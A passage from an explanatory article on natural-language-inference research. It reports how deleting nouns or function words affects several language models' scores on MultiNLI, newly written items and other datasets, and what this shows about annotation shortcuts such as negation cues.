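If cues in the hypothesis explain the robustness, deleting words should lower a model's score less on pairs that have such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to split the pairs into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI. On MultiNLI, deleting the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. Keeping only nouns and verbs lowered it more on the easy pairs. That edit removes "not," "no" and "never," the strongest known cues for contradiction.

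Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model showed the same reversal, but the commercial models showed no consistent effect. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were missing. The MultiNLI results therefore support the shortcut explanation mainly for three open models.

New sentence pairs gave more uniform results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others had to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer. Of the 368 items, 168 are in MultiNLI's style, 148 are free of the known cues, and 52 pair sentences from earlier and later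 versions of Wikipedia articles.

| What remains of the sentences | Share kept, MultiNLI style | Share kept, without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

In the first row, all eight models kept more on the MultiNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. In the second row, which leaves out Grok, all seven models kept less on those items when the function words were missing. Memorization cannot be the reason, because no model could have memorized these items. The effect in the first row ranges from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen3.8-27B.

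However, known cues do not account for the whole gap between MultiNLI and ANLI. OLMo 3 32B kept 75% on the new MultiNLI-style items, 57% on those without known cues and 19% on ANLI. The second drop is about twice as large as the first. Unidentified cues and the greater difficulty of ANLI may contribute to it. The two kinds of new item also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length.

A model that still performs well after part of its input is deleted is not necessarily using a shortcut, either. On yes/no questions from the biomedical dataset BioASQ, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passage was removed. The questions contained almost no cues to the answers, so the models had probably learned the answers already.

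### Why the deletions do not test word relations

In Breaking NLI, the label depends on how two words are related, and deleting the nouns removes many of the words being compared. For example, "The is holding a" no longer shows whether the instrument was a saxophone or an electric guitar. A model that still predicts "contradiction" must be using something else, and failure on this input doesn't show whether the model can distinguish the two instruments.

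The 2026 results show that a model can get much of its MultiNLI score without using the nouns. This helps explain how earlier models with high scores could have learned so little about countries or planets, but it does not show that current models lack this knowledge. On the intact new items without known cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can make inferences when the usual cues are absent. However, those items were fairly easy, and their labels do not depend on a single pair of words. A direct comparison with the models of 2018 would need newly written pairs like those in Breaking NLI, with as many entailments as contradictions and a prompt that states the same-event rule.
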